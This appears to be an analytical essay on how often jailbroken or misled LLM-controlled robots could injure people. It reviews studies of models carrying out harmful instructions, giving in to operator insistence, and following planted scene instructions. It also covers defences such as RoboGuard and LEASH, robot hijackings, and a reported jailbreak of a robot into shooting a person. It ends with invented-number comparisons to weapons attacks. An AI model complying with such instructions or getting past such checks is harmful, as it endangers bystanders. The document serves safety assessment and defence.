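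Only one of the five instructions was openly violent. It told the robot to stab the thing that wasn't the bread, which was a baby doll. The others sounded ordinary but were dangerous because of the objects involved. One was to put a can of compressed air on a burner. Models complied with that instruction in 174 runs and never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability in any of them, although the same models raised these dangers when asked in text.

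Whether a robot fails to notice a danger or ignores it makes little difference to an attacker. Someone who already knows that an object is dangerous can give an innocent-sounding instruction, which the robot may carry out without noticing the danger. The acceptance step is then hardly an obstacle, and the attacker may not need a jailbreak.

The models were more cautious about open violence. When directing the real robot's grippers, they refused to stab the doll in 70 of 118 trials (59%). Of the 69 refusals that came before any movement, 35 were based on the possibility that the doll was a real infant. The models might therefore refuse more often if the target were a real person, but they would have to recognise the person, and one OpenAI model never recognised the doll as human-shaped.

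*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026) found an even sharper contrast in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. The model controlled a small robot arm and received instructions such as putting a knife in a toy basket. It refused in none of the 15 trials. When Grover then showed it the camera images from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction, it declined all 15 times. The robot's software let the model stop early only if the robot could not achieve the goal. Grover suggests that the model could recognise the danger but that nothing in the software prompted it to consider whether to proceed.

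Alt found a much smaller problem in models from some of the same companies. The instructions in its benchmark were harmless in themselves but dangerous because of something in the scene. Across six models, the share of dangerous tasks in which the model took the unsafe action rose from 14% in chat to 47% when it controlled a simulated arm. The whole increase came from the three open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%. Two OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, stayed at or below 10% in every setting, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31% without a clear trend.

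GPT-6 Astra was cautious in Alt's tests but attempted the task in all 15 of Grover's trials. Alt's simulated robot let the model speak to the operator through a command and stop at any point, while Grover's offered no comparable way to object. The model also chose among broad actions such as picking up and pouring in Alt's tests, but had to work out the position of each joint in Grover's. Neither experiment tested which difference was responsible. In either case, an assessor can't apply a model's acceptance rate on one robot to another that runs different software.

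A model that refuses at first may still comply if the operator insists. In Alt's benchmark, the operator responded to a refusal by insisting up to three times, without giving any new information about the danger. Models gave in about twice as often when controlling a robot as they did in chat. An attacker can insist too, so a rate that counts only the first answer may be too low.

### Completing the motion

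A robot that accepts a harmful instruction may still fail to carry it out. In Grover's 15 trials, GPT-6 Astra always attempted the harmful action but completed it only four times. It got a tablet into a children's snack bowl in three of five trials and chocolate onto a cat's plate in one of five, but never got the knife into the toy basket. In all 11 failures, the model gave up because it had trouble handling the object. The completion rate is 27%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 52% if the trials are independent.

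The same model, GPT-6 Astra, did much better in an earlier release of the benchmark by Sun and colleagues, which Grover cites. It carried out 60% of 100 harmful instructions, including 17 of 20 attempts to stab the doll. It did much worse on ordinary tasks in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), which records one full success in 33 trials on real arms. The trials were a diagnostic sample, not an official score. Much of the difference probably comes from the robot and the precision each task demands. Putting a tablet in a bowl requires a good grip and an accurate release, while hitting something may require neither.

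Sun and Zhang's results suggest that completion rates could rise quickly. None of the three OpenAI models they tested refused any task, so every failure was an unsuccessful attempt. When GPT-6 Astra spent more effort on reasoning, its overall success rate rose from 72% to 94%. In the small group of tasks with a malicious user, seven or eight depending on the model setting, it rose from 50% to 100%. An assessor whose estimate relies on a robot's clumsiness should therefore record the date of the estimate, as with estimates that rely on an attacker's lack of laboratory skill.

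Most of these successes took place in simulation, and in nearly half of the 36 tasks nobody meant any harm. Sun and Zhang also ran five tasks once each on a real robot arm, and all five succeeded. Three involved making offensive drawings on a whiteboard, and the other two involved getting a bare memory module wet. The trials show that a real robot can complete such tasks, but none came close to injuring anyone.

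A robot that fails at its task can still do damage. Li and colleagues mention an evaluation in which researchers stopped testing a frontier model on real robots because its unsafe actions had damaged the hardware. An assessor who counts every failed attempt as harmless may therefore miss some accidental injuries.

Combining an acceptance rate from one set of tasks with a completion rate from another is also risky. The models tested by Sun and colleagues refused 18% of real trials overall, which suggests an acceptance rate of 82%, but the acceptance rate for the doll was only 41%. An assessor who used the overall rate to estimate the risk of a stabbing would get a figure twice as high as one based on the doll trials.

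### Models that output motion directly

In the systems described so far, a language model writes a plan or chooses commands, and it can refuse in words. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) points out that the VLAs it examines cannot refuse, because they can output only actions.

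Such a robot has no refusal to get around, so giving it a harmful instruction is not really a jailbreak. Unless something outside the model screens the instruction, an assessor can set the probability of acceptance at 1. Screening works best on blunt requests and worst on ordinary acts with a harmful purpose, and in some of the tests up to 95% of harmful runs ended with the task done and no warning.

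Training a model to control a robot may also remove information that a safety check could use. The researchers tried to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones using the model's internal activity. This worked almost perfectly on the language and vision models the VLAs were built from, but much less well after robot training, especially when an instruction only implied the harm.

These robots are limited mainly by what they have learned to do. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, explains that most VLAs learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. A robot may be unable to perform a harmful action that resembles nothing in those demonstrations, even though it can't refuse to try. Sun and Zhang give the example of drawing prohibited images, which their coding agents could do and earlier VLAs could not. An assessor testing a VLA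 should therefore concentrate on whether the harmful motion is close to something the robot already does well.

### Attacks that only make the robot fail

In many published attacks on VLAs, the attacker can't choose what the robot does. The survey covers attacks that distort the robot's camera input and others that freeze the robot in place. Researchers can count these attacks as successes when the robot fails at its task, for example by missing a cup it should have picked up, even though the attacker has not made the robot hurt anyone.

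These success rates shouldn't go into an estimate of deliberate harm. If an attack makes a robot fail in 90 of 100 trials, and in two of those failures the arm swings into the space where a person would stand, the attack success rate is 90% but the rate of dangerous motion is 2%. The attacker also can't control which two trials those are.

Failure can itself be dangerous. A car that freezes on a motorway could cause a crash, and a robot that stops while helping someone out of bed could let them fall. An attacker who can only make a robot fail has to do so at such a moment to cause injury, so the chance of injury depends on how much of its working time the robot spends on tasks where stopping or missing would hurt someone.

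## Judging how often harmful robot motion injures someone

A robot can complete a harmful motion without hurting anyone. An injury happens only if every protective layer fails, a person is within reach and doesn't get away, and the contact is hard enough to injure. A protective layer is anything outside the model's own refusals that can stop or weaken the motion, such as a speed limit, a collision sensor or a fence. Nobody can ethically let a jailbroken robot strike people to see how often this happens, so an assessor has to estimate the probability from safety engineering, tests of single layers and accident records.

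### How machine-safety standards estimate injury

ISO 12100, the international standard for assessing the risks of machinery, treats risk as a combination of how severe the harm would be and how probable it is. That probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For a factory robot, an assessor might record a crushed hand as the severity, a technician who enters the robot's enclosure twice a week as the exposure, a sensor that sometimes fails as the occurrence, and an arm slow enough to dodge as the avoidance.

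These elements match the end of the robot's causal chain quite well. Exposure is the chance that someone is within reach, and avoidance is the chance that they get away. The hazardous event is a dangerous motion that gets past the protective layers, and severity depends on how hard the contact is. But assessors usually rate each element on a short scale, such as "seldom" or "frequent", and combine the ratings with a chart. The result helps a designer see which hazards need the most work, but it isn't a probability that an assessor could multiply by a jailbreak's success rate.

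ISO 12100 also sets an order for reducing risk. Designers first make the machine itself safer, for example by making it lighter or slower, then add guards and sensors, and use warnings only for the remaining risk. An attacker will ignore warnings and may manage to disable a sensor, but cannot increase the robot's weight.

ISO 10218 applies this approach to industrial robots. Its 2025 edition includes limits on contact force and pressure that were previously in a separate document on robots working beside people. It also addresses cybersecurity where an intrusion could affect safety. The standard does not cover consumer products or service robots in places open to the public, so a robot dog in a home or hotel lobby is outside its scope.

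### Why accident estimates can fail against an attacker

Accident estimates usually assume that faults are unrelated to whether someone is nearby. If someone is within reach of a robot 2% of the time, a random fault has about a 2% chance of happening while they are there. An attacker in the same room can raise that chance by waiting until someone is close. If the attacker plants an instruction in an email and cannot see the robot, the chance is closer to 2%.

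The other steps can change as well, since an attacker may choose a victim who is asleep or facing the other way. With invented figures, the difference could look like this:

| Step | Random fault | Attacker in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Protective layers fail | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Someone is within reach | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| They do not get away | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The contact is hard enough to injure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
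| Injury per harmful motion | 0.0025 | 0.18 |

The attacker's motion is 72 times as likely to injure someone, although the robot and its protective layers are the same.

The first row may also overstate how well the defences work. If two protective layers each fail independently once in 100 times, both fail together once in 10,000. But one computer may run both layers, and an attacker who takes it over defeats them together. Designers who follow ISO 12100 consider only misuse that results from predictable human behaviour, such as a worker reaching past a guard to save time, and not someone studying the guard in order to defeat it. Similarly, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* that traditional robot safety methods often rely on precise specifications for unchanging environments without an adversary.

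Some safety layers should withstand a jailbreak better than others. For example, a speed limit in the controller underneath the language model still applies, and removing it would take a separate break-in.

### RoboGuard

A protective layer can also check the language model's plan before the robot carries it out. Ravichandran and colleagues built one such layer, RoboGuard, to stop the jailbreaks they had demonstrated in 2024.

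The robot's designer gives RoboGuard some general rules, such as not physically harming anyone, and a description of the robot's commands. As the robot works, it keeps a map of the places, objects and people around it. A second language model uses the rules and the map to work out, step by step, what each rule requires in that setting. It might produce a rule that the robot must never go to a particular person's position, or that it must leave a doorway soon after entering it. This second model does not receive the user's request, so a jailbreak written for the planning model cannot reach it directly.

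The second model writes its conclusions as constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always, never or eventually happen. Conventional software translates the proposed plan into the same language and checks it against every constraint. If the plan satisfies them all, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces it with behaviour that satisfies them. A prompt cannot persuade the software to skip this check, but the check is only as good as the constraints. When Ravichandran and colleagues removed the second model's step-by-step reasoning, the attack success rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, because the model missed some constraints and got others wrong.

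The main simulation used ten wordings of each of the seven harmful tasks from 2024, in three kinds of environment. RoboGuard cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 92.3% to 2.3%. The rate was 5.2% when the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal state and adapt to it. On a real Jackal, the wheeled robot from the earlier experiments, the attack succeeded on all 35 harmful requests without RoboGuard and on none with it. The robot still completed all the safe tasks.

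The useful figure for the causal chain is the share of otherwise successful attacks that get through, which is about 2.5% in the simulation (2.3 ÷ 92.3), or 5.6% for the better-informed attacker if the same 92.3% is the right baseline. The 35 requests to the real robot covered only seven tasks, and zero successes in seven is compatible with a true rate of up to 35%.

These are rates of unsafe plans, and nobody in the experiments was at risk of injury. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. In one trial, the Jackal received an order to find a person and collide with them. The map showed nobody at first, so RoboGuard had no constraint to apply and let the robot explore. Once the robot detected a person, RoboGuard added a constraint and blocked the approach. If the robot's sensors had missed the person, RoboGuard would not have blocked it. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that robot perception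 is noisy and open to attack, and that temporal logic may be the wrong language where safety depends on continuous motion. For example, passing close to someone may be safe at low speed but dangerous at full speed.

### What the RoboRisk figures measure

In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report results for much newer models. They built RoboRisk, a benchmark with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical robot arm, and a protective layer, also called LEASH. The layer uses a fast AI model to score the user's request, then each action the planning model proposes, and then each moment when the robot is about to open its gripper or pour something. It blocks anything that scores too low. The planning model and all three checks use the same written safety policy.

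In simulation, LEASH reduced the harm rate from 11.23% to 0.00% for GPT-6 Astra and from 61.23% to 12.68% for GPT-6 Luna, a weaker OpenAI model. Few of the tasks include an attacker, so these figures mostly don't measure protection against attackers.

Twelve of the 92 tasks contain an instruction planted in the scene, on a note, a label or a screen. Neither model caused harm in these tasks even without LEASH, so these tasks contributed nothing to either reduction. In another 29 tasks, the user asks for something unsafe, such as putting a phone in water. The user could be malicious or careless, but does not try to jailbreak the model. In the other 51, the danger comes from the route, a sudden event, or something the robot should remember from earlier, such as an allergy. Without LEASH, 31 of GPT-6 Astra's 276 runs were harmful, and 20 of those were in tasks that required a safer plan, such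 as carrying a drink around a laptop instead of over it.

Not every system that Zhu and colleagues tested scored zero for planted instructions. Without LEASH, another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, followed a planted instruction in one of 36 runs and lifted a knife instead of the ketchup. RoboAPI, a commercial service for controlling robot arms, caused harm in two of six such runs on a smaller set of tasks, though its poor control of the arm may explain some of that harm.

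RoboRisk's definition of harm includes damage to objects, as well as situations that would probably have caused damage if nobody had intervened. A robot that carries a cup of milk over a power strip has caused harm under this definition, even if it spills nothing. An assessor therefore cannot tell from the 11.23% figure how often anyone would have been hurt.

LEASH may also protect less well against a jailbreak than against a careless request. Its first check blocked only about half of the unsafe requests in simulation. GPT-6 Astra, guided by the safety policy, refused the rest, and jailbreaks are designed to defeat such refusals. The checks also take the user's instruction as input, unlike RoboGuard's second model, so an attacker might mislead both the planner and the checks with the same words. Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

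Each check takes about 1.5 to 2 seconds. The robot waits for approval, so the delay mostly just slows it down, but someone can step into its path after the check has finished. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers up to three metres while a new check runs. In their survey of attacks on robots and defences, Li and colleagues warn that a correct safety decision may come too late when milliseconds matter. A sensor that stops the motors on contact can be much faster, but it cannot detect that a phone should not go in water. The two kinds of safeguard address different failures, so an assessor should credit each only for the motions it can stop.

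### Being within reach and getting away

In June 2026 a humanoid robot kicked a small child in the stomach at a public demonstration (Prada, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*). The robot, a Unitree G1, was performing a programmed spinning kick when the child walked into its space, according to Newsbeast's *Ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ «χάνει τον έλεγχο» και «επιτίθεται» σε εργαζομένους*. Engineers said it was working as intended. No attacker was involved, and the kick would have hurt no one if the child had stayed back.

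A person's presence can also change what the model agrees to do. In one physical RoboRisk task, the robot had to move a cleaver past a mannequin's hand, and in another it had to put a small knife down close to the hand. Without LEASH, four of the five models declined both tasks and did not move the robot arm. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip during development, the same models started immediately. Each model had only one recorded run per task, but the contrast suggests that acceptance and exposure are not independent. An assessor who measures acceptance in an empty room and multiplies it by the chance that someone is nearby may overestimate the risk from these models.

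A jailbreak might remove that caution. Robey and colleagues got their robots to accept orders to collide with people, although they used older models. The fifth model in the RoboRisk tests, Grok 4.7, caused harm by the benchmark's definition in both tasks without a jailbreak.

Whether the person gets away depends on how much warning they have and how well they can move. Language models currently control robots slowly. A simulated RoboRisk task took about four minutes on average, which would give an alert bystander plenty of time to leave, though a single movement within that time could still be sudden. Someone in a hospital bed could not leave. Care robots work beside the people least able to avoid them, so an avoidance rate from a factory does not apply to a hospital ward.

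### How hard the contact is

A moving machine's kinetic energy, half its mass times the square of its speed, is a rough guide to the damage it can do. A 15 kg robot, about the weight of a Go2, carries about 17 joules at 1.5 metres per second. A 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h carries about 145,000 joules, over 8,000 times as much. The car is 100 times as heavy and about 9.3 times as fast, which multiplies the energy by a further 86 because speed is squared.

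An assessor can use energy to rank machines by the most harm they could do, but it is a poor predictor of the injury from a particular contact. A 0.35-gram steel pellet at 100 metres per second carries less than 2 joules and can still blind someone. A slow arm that pins a hand against a table keeps pushing after the first contact, so its energy on arrival understates the danger.

The object a robot holds may matter more than its speed. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes tests in which researchers at the German Aerospace Center had lightweight robots strike soft tissue with tools such as a screwdriver and a knife. Without collision detection, the tools penetrated deeply. An assessor who assumes a bare gripper will underestimate the severity if an attacker can tell the robot to pick up a knife first. However, that attack would fail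 if the model refused the instruction or the robot didn't grasp the knife securely.

### What workplace injuries show

Robots have injured people at work for decades, almost always by accident. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths involving robots in a national record of workplace deaths, or fewer than two a year. The robot was fixed in place in 34 of the 41 cases. In 32 of the 41, the record describes the robot making contact with the person while moving under its own power. Twenty-four of the deaths happened during maintenance.

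The count depends on how "robot" is defined. Layne found no clear definition and relied on keywords in short descriptions of each death. According to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*, researchers at the same agency had earlier counted 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, about 50% more than Layne counted and over a shorter period.

Maintenance is dangerous because it takes people past the fence. In a 1984 case that Layne describes, a worker entered a robot's enclosure without shutting off the power, and the arm struck him. In the first known US death, in 1979, a robot arm hit a worker at a car plant and kept working, and nobody found him for 30 minutes. The fence protected people by keeping them out of reach, and these machines had little else to prevent an injury once someone was inside. Many newer robots that take spoken instructions work without a fence, so they depend on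 other safeguards all the time.

Nonfatal injuries are more common than deaths and less well studied, as *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020* (2026) notes. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents in Korea between 2009 and 2019 that injured people working with robots, 355 of them in manufacturing. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of severe injuries reported to the US workplace safety regulator, highlights finger amputations and calls for sensors that can detect a single hand or finger. A system that detects only whole people may miss the part of the body most at risk.

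None of these records gives the probability that a harmful motion injures someone, because nobody counts the dangerous motions that missed. A moving robot was involved in 32 of 41 deaths, but that 78% is a share of deaths and can't be used as the chance that contact with a moving robot is fatal. The records also mostly concern heavy industrial arms. They are good evidence that robots can kill when a person is within reach and no layer stops the motion, but an assessor can't use them to estimate how often an attacker would kill someone with a much lighter machine.

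### Takeovers and the search for an injury

In May 2024, hackers took control of Ecovacs robot vacuums in several US cities, Australia's ABC News reported that October. They shouted racist abuse through the speakers and, in one home, chased the family's dog with the vacuum. The hackers exploited security flaws, and the vacuums had no language model to jailbreak. The attacks show that some people will misuse a robot once they control it, but a robot vacuum can do little physical harm.

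More capable machines have similar flaws. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes how the security researcher Olivier Laflamme gained full control of a Unitree G1 humanoid from within Bluetooth range, without a password. An attacker with that control might be able to switch off any safety software running on the robot's computer, whereas a jailbreak would leave that software in place. Modern Robotics considers the practical risk to most UK households small at present.

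Researchers have also staged attacks that end in physical contact. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, reports a demonstration at the Black Hat security conference in which a Go2 "attacked" a person after a conversation. A team that included Binghamton University's Shiqi Zhang tampered with the language model that ran a mobile robot, and the robot turned its knife on a fake human hand instead of slicing an apple. 24tv.ua's *Инженеры смогли обмануть робота так, чтобы тот отрезал пальцы пользователя* reports that the hand and the knife were both plastic, so the headline of DeGeurin (2026), *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, describes a possible injury, not an actual one. The attack was also not a jailbreak, because the attacker had to corrupt the model before anyone used it.

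The closest thing to an injury from a jailbroken robot appears in a video from December 2025. According to Techlusive's *YouTuber Bypasses AI Safety and Gets ChatGPT-Powered Robot to Shoot Him* (2025), a YouTuber gave a BB gun to Max, a robot running on ChatGPT. The robot refused to shoot him until he bypassed its safeguards, then shot him in the chest, causing visible pain. Nobody appears to have verified the video independently. Even if it is genuine, the YouTuber removed uncertainties that an attacker would face by supplying the weapon, standing in front of it and not trying to get away.

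Two searches of news coverage found no case of a jailbroken robot injuring someone who had not agreed to take part. The strength of this evidence depends on how many people have tried to cause such an injury. If 100 malicious jailbreaks of robots had caused no injuries, the true injury rate would probably be below about 3%. If there had been only three, a rate as high as 63% would still be plausible. Nobody knows how many malicious jailbreaks there have been, and the number may well be close to zero, because few members of the public can yet instruct a robot capable of hurting someone. The searches could also have missed injuries, since a minor one might never reach the news and an investigator might record a jailbreak as a malfunction.

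### Attacks on industrial machinery

Attackers have had longer to work on industrial control systems than on robots. These systems are the computers that run equipment such as power grids and chemical plants. If taking control of machinery easily led to injury, attacks on these systems should have injured people.

*The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) divides an attack on an industrial control system into two stages. In the first, the attackers break into the network and gather information about the plant. In the second, they have to develop an attack for that particular process, test it, deliver it, install it and carry it out. Its effect depends partly on how well they know the machinery. Someone who has reached the controls of a chemical plant may not know which valve would do harm, or when.

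On 23 December 2015 attackers cut the power to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine. According to the programme for the SANS Institute's *European ICS Security Summit* (2016), where Assante and Lee presented their analysis, malware enabled the attack but did not cause the outage. The attackers cut the power themselves by operating the grid's controls. There were no reports of injuries, although a long winter power cut can endanger people.

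In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers are meant to shut the process down before an explosion or a gas release, and the malware, known as Triton, could have left the plant without that protection. But something went wrong with the intrusion, and the controllers shut the plant down because their designers had made them stop the process whenever they detected a fault in themselves. Nobody was hurt. An ordinary accident estimate would not have included someone deliberately reprogramming the last protective layer.

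These cases support the view that further steps separate control of a machine from an injury, but the support is weaker for LLM-controlled robots. The language model does much of the second stage for the attacker, who does not have to study the machine for months. Industrial plants also keep most people away from dangerous equipment, while a household robot works around people. The attackers in Ukraine seem to have wanted a power cut, so the absence of injuries there is weak evidence of what happens when attackers aim to injure people.

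## Comparing likelihood per attack with expected harm

Once an assessor has a probability for every step, they can multiply the probabilities along each of the two causal chains and compare the results. The attack that is more likely to hurt someone may not be the one that does more harm on average. Every input in the example below is invented, because no study has measured a full set for either attack. The example shows how the comparison works and what would reverse it, but not how dangerous either attack is.

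### One attempt of each kind

In both cases an attempt begins when someone who intends to hurt people starts trying to jailbreak a model. It succeeds if it injures at least one person.

| Robot step | Invented chance | Weapons step | Invented chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model accepts the instruction | 0.5 | Acquisition | 0.1 |
| The robot can run the plan | 0.5 | Production | 0.05 |
| No protective layer stops the motion | 0.4 | Preparation for use | 0.1 |
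| Someone is exposed | 0.5 | Delivery | 0.3 |
| The contact injures them | 0.2 | | |
| **All steps** | **0.01** | **All steps** | **0.00015** |

The weapons attacker is committed, meaning they attempt every step after obtaining the text. The chatbot's acceptance has no row because the example sets its probability at 1, assuming that someone alone with a chatbot can reword a request until it works. By contrast, an attacker standing near the intended victim may get only one chance to make a robot obey.

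The robot attack injures someone in 1 of every 100 attempts, and the weapons attack in about 1 of every 6,700. The robot attack is about 67 times more likely to cause harm (0.01 ÷ 0.00015), even though its chain has five steps and the weapons chain has four.

### The break-even severity

The two attacks have the same expected harm per attempt (probability of success times average harm) when the weapon's average harm reaches a break-even severity:

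break-even severity = harm per robot success × (robot probability ÷ weapons probability)

Suppose that one in ten successful robot attacks kills one person, an average of 0.1 deaths per success. The break-even severity for weapons attacks is then 0.1 × 66.7, or about 6.7 deaths per success, at which both kinds of attack cause an average of one death per 1,000 attempts. If successful weapons attacks kill more people than that on average, they have the higher expected harm despite being about 67 times less likely to succeed.

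Past attacks fall on both sides of this figure. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people, and the Tokyo subway attack killed thirteen. If the letters are typical, expected deaths are slightly higher for the robot. If the subway attack is typical, they are about twice as high for the weapon as for the robot.

The unit of harm also matters. If a successful robot attack injures one person on average, the break-even is 67 injuries, and the subway attack injured more than 5,500 people. The letters cost the United States over $1 billion in response and recovery, according to *Health Security Takes on New Vivid Forms*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. If an assessor values each death at $10 million and ignores other costs of a robot attack, the break-even is about $67 million. The letters' total, deaths included, is roughly $1.05 billion, nearly 16 times that. The robot's expected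 harm is slightly higher when only deaths are counted, but the weapon's is much higher once the cost of the response is added.

The figure of 0.1 deaths per robot success is probably too high for a robot dog and may be too low for a vehicle. The break-even is proportional to this figure, so it is 0.67 at 0.01 deaths per success and 67 for a vehicle that kills one person per success.

### Changing one input at a time

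| Change to the example | Robot probability ÷ weapons probability | Break-even deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 6.7 |
| Automation raises production from 0.05 to 0.5 | 6.7 | 0.67 |
| A second, independent acquisition route with a 0.1 chance | 35 | 3.5 |
| Every weapons step has a 0.3 chance | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Protective layers let through 2.5% of harmful motions | 4.2 | 0.42 |
| The robot always accepts, and exposure rises to 0.9 | 240 | 24 |

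After automation, the robot is still 6.7 times more likely than the weapon to cause harm, but the weapon would now have the higher expected harm even if it killed only one person per success. Progress in laboratory automation could therefore reverse the ranking by expected harm without changing the ranking by likelihood.

The row with a 0.3 chance at every weapons step is a guess at the odds for something closer to a conventional bomb. In that row, the difference in likelihood almost disappears. Jailbroken text can contribute to attacks with very different causal chains, so an assessor needs a separate calculation for each kind of weapon.

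The 2.5% in the next row is the share of attacks that got past RoboGuard in simulation. A robot's owner can install a protective layer, and a good one reduces the robot's lead about as much as a tenfold improvement in weapons production does.

Errors in the inputs also multiply. Suppose the assessor knows each of the four weapons probabilities only to within a factor of three. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the product is uncertain by a factor of about nine. The break-even then lies between 0.74 and 60 deaths. If all four errors go in the same direction, perhaps because the assessor has misjudged the attackers' skill, the factor is 81 and the range is 0.08 to 540 deaths.

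An assessor who is this uncertain should average the weapons probability, not the break-even, because the possibility that weapons attacks are much easier than expected affects expected harm more than the possibility that they are much harder. For example, if the probability is equally likely to be ten times lower or ten times higher than the central figure, the break-evens are 67 and 0.67 deaths, which average about 34. But the average probability is 0.076%, five times the central figure, which gives a break-even of only 1.3 deaths.

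These figures are absolute probabilities, so they include weapons attempts that would have succeeded without a chatbot. Suppose the model multiplies the chance of production by 1.32, the combined estimate from the large novice trial, and leaves the other steps unchanged. About three-quarters of the weapons probability would then exist without the model. The model contributes the remaining 0.0036%, which raises the break-even to 27.5 deaths. The robot figure needs the same adjustment. If half the robot attackers would otherwise have injured their victim by hand, the robot's contribution is halved and the break-even falls to about 14.

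### Moving the starting event

The probabilities in the example start from the first jailbreak attempt, but causal distance starts from a successful jailbreak. Starting there removes the robot's acceptance step, which doubles the robot attack's probability of harm to 2% and the break-even point to 13.3 deaths.

Starting the calculation earlier, before the attacker has access, has a much larger effect in the opposite direction. If only 2% of people who want to use a robot as a weapon can reach a suitable one, while everyone can reach a chatbot, the robot attack succeeds in 0.02% of cases. It is then only 1.3 times as likely as the weapons attack to hurt someone, and the break-even is 0.13 deaths.

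The largest change comes from dropping the assumption that the weapons attacker is committed. If only 1% of those who obtain the text act on it, the weapons probability falls to 0.00015%. No such filter applies to the robot attack, so the break-even rises to about 667 deaths. The weapons probability falls because the assessor has counted 100 times as many people as attackers, most of whom never tried anything, and not because weapons attacks are any safer.

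There is some justification for treating chatbots and robots differently. A person who obtains weapons-related text may be curious or testing the chatbot and has yet to do anything harmful, while a person who orders a robot to strike someone has already acted. But researchers and pranksters jailbreak robots too, often with nobody in danger. If half of those who get a robot to accept a harmful instruction intend harm, the break-even is about 333 deaths, and if only 1% do, it returns to 6.7. The assessor has to estimate intent in both cases and can't assume that everyone who jailbreaks a robot intends harm.

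### Why rare, very large attacks dominate the average

Most successful weapons attacks could kill few people and the average could still be high. In this invented distribution, nine out of ten successes kill one person:

| Deaths in a successful attack | Share of successes | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9% | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
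| **Average** | | **12.7** |

The largest attacks make up one in a thousand of the weapon's successes but account for nearly four-fifths of its average deaths per success. That average is above the break-even of 6.7 deaths, so the weapon has higher expected harm than the robot. If the largest attacks are excluded, the average falls to 2.7 and the robot has the higher expected harm. The ranking therefore depends on an outcome that occurs once in almost seven million attempts, and it would reverse if that outcome made up fewer than about one success in 2,500.

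An assessor could rarely settle this from a historical record. Suppose the record covered 100 successful weapons attacks, far more than exist for biological weapons. About 90% of the time, it would include no attack that killed 10,000 people, and the observed average would be near 2.7 deaths per attack. In the other 10% or so, one such attack would push the average above 100. The observed average would almost never be close to the true one. A record of 100 successful robot attacks, each killing at most one person, would be much more informative. The assessor would expect about ten deaths and would usually see between four and sixteen.

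In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large outcomes are likely enough to dominate the average. One common form is a power law, in which the chance that a successful attack kills at least x people is x^−α. A lower α means a heavier tail. With α at 1.1 and a harm ceiling of 1,000 deaths, a successful attack kills 6.0 people on average, which is below the break-even. With a ceiling of a million deaths, the average is 8.5, which is above it. The choice of ceiling therefore reverses the ranking, even though only about one successful attack in 2,000 would reach even the lower ceiling.

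The exponent has a similar effect. Raising α from 1.1 to 1.2 cuts the average under the higher ceiling from 8.5 to 5.7, so the robot again has the higher expected harm. An assessor would need details of roughly 500 successful attacks to tell those two values of α apart reliably.

The harm from biological attacks has a heavy tail because some agents spread by themselves. Montague points out that an agent that can't spread is only as powerful as its means of delivery, much like a chemical weapon. One that spreads can reach people far from the original release. A robot causes no further harm once it stops, unless the attacker can control many robots at once or use one to trigger something larger, such as a fire.

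Montague also argues that a new agent released without extensive testing would probably fail to spread. If so, a poorly resourced attacker with a jailbroken chatbot has almost no chance of causing the outcome in the table's bottom row. The average for such attackers would then be nearer 2.7 than 12.7, and the example would favour the robot. Whether weak attackers can cause that outcome is therefore a central disagreement in the comparison. The novice trials don't test this, because they stop at laboratory work.

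### Estimating attacks that have not happened

If assessors can't estimate the probability of the largest attacks from experience, they need another method. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes combining written scenarios with numerical estimates. One group writes a detailed account of a possible catastrophe, including who does what and in which order. A separate group of insurance underwriters then estimates how often such an event would happen and how large the losses would be. An agency adds these estimates to those for events that have already occurred, publishes the result and commissions another scenario.

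The method addresses what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen. Carpenter and colleagues work out how much an analyst with this habit would miss. They suppose that the analyst still notices a share π of the imagined risks. If those events happen at a rate λ and cause an average loss ξ, the analyst's estimate is too low by

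(1 − π) × λ × ξ

For example, the imagined events might occur once a century and kill 1,000 people on average, which is ten expected deaths a year. An analyst who noticed 30% of this risk would miss seven of those deaths and understate how much losses can vary from year to year.

This formula measures the shortfall relative to the scenario-based estimate, which may itself be wrong. Leaving positive terms out of a sum always makes it smaller, so the result can't show that the scenarios were realistic or their probabilities accurate. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses but assume that these errors average zero. If vivid scenarios led underwriters to consistently overestimate losses, the total would be too high, and there might never be a real event that revealed the error.

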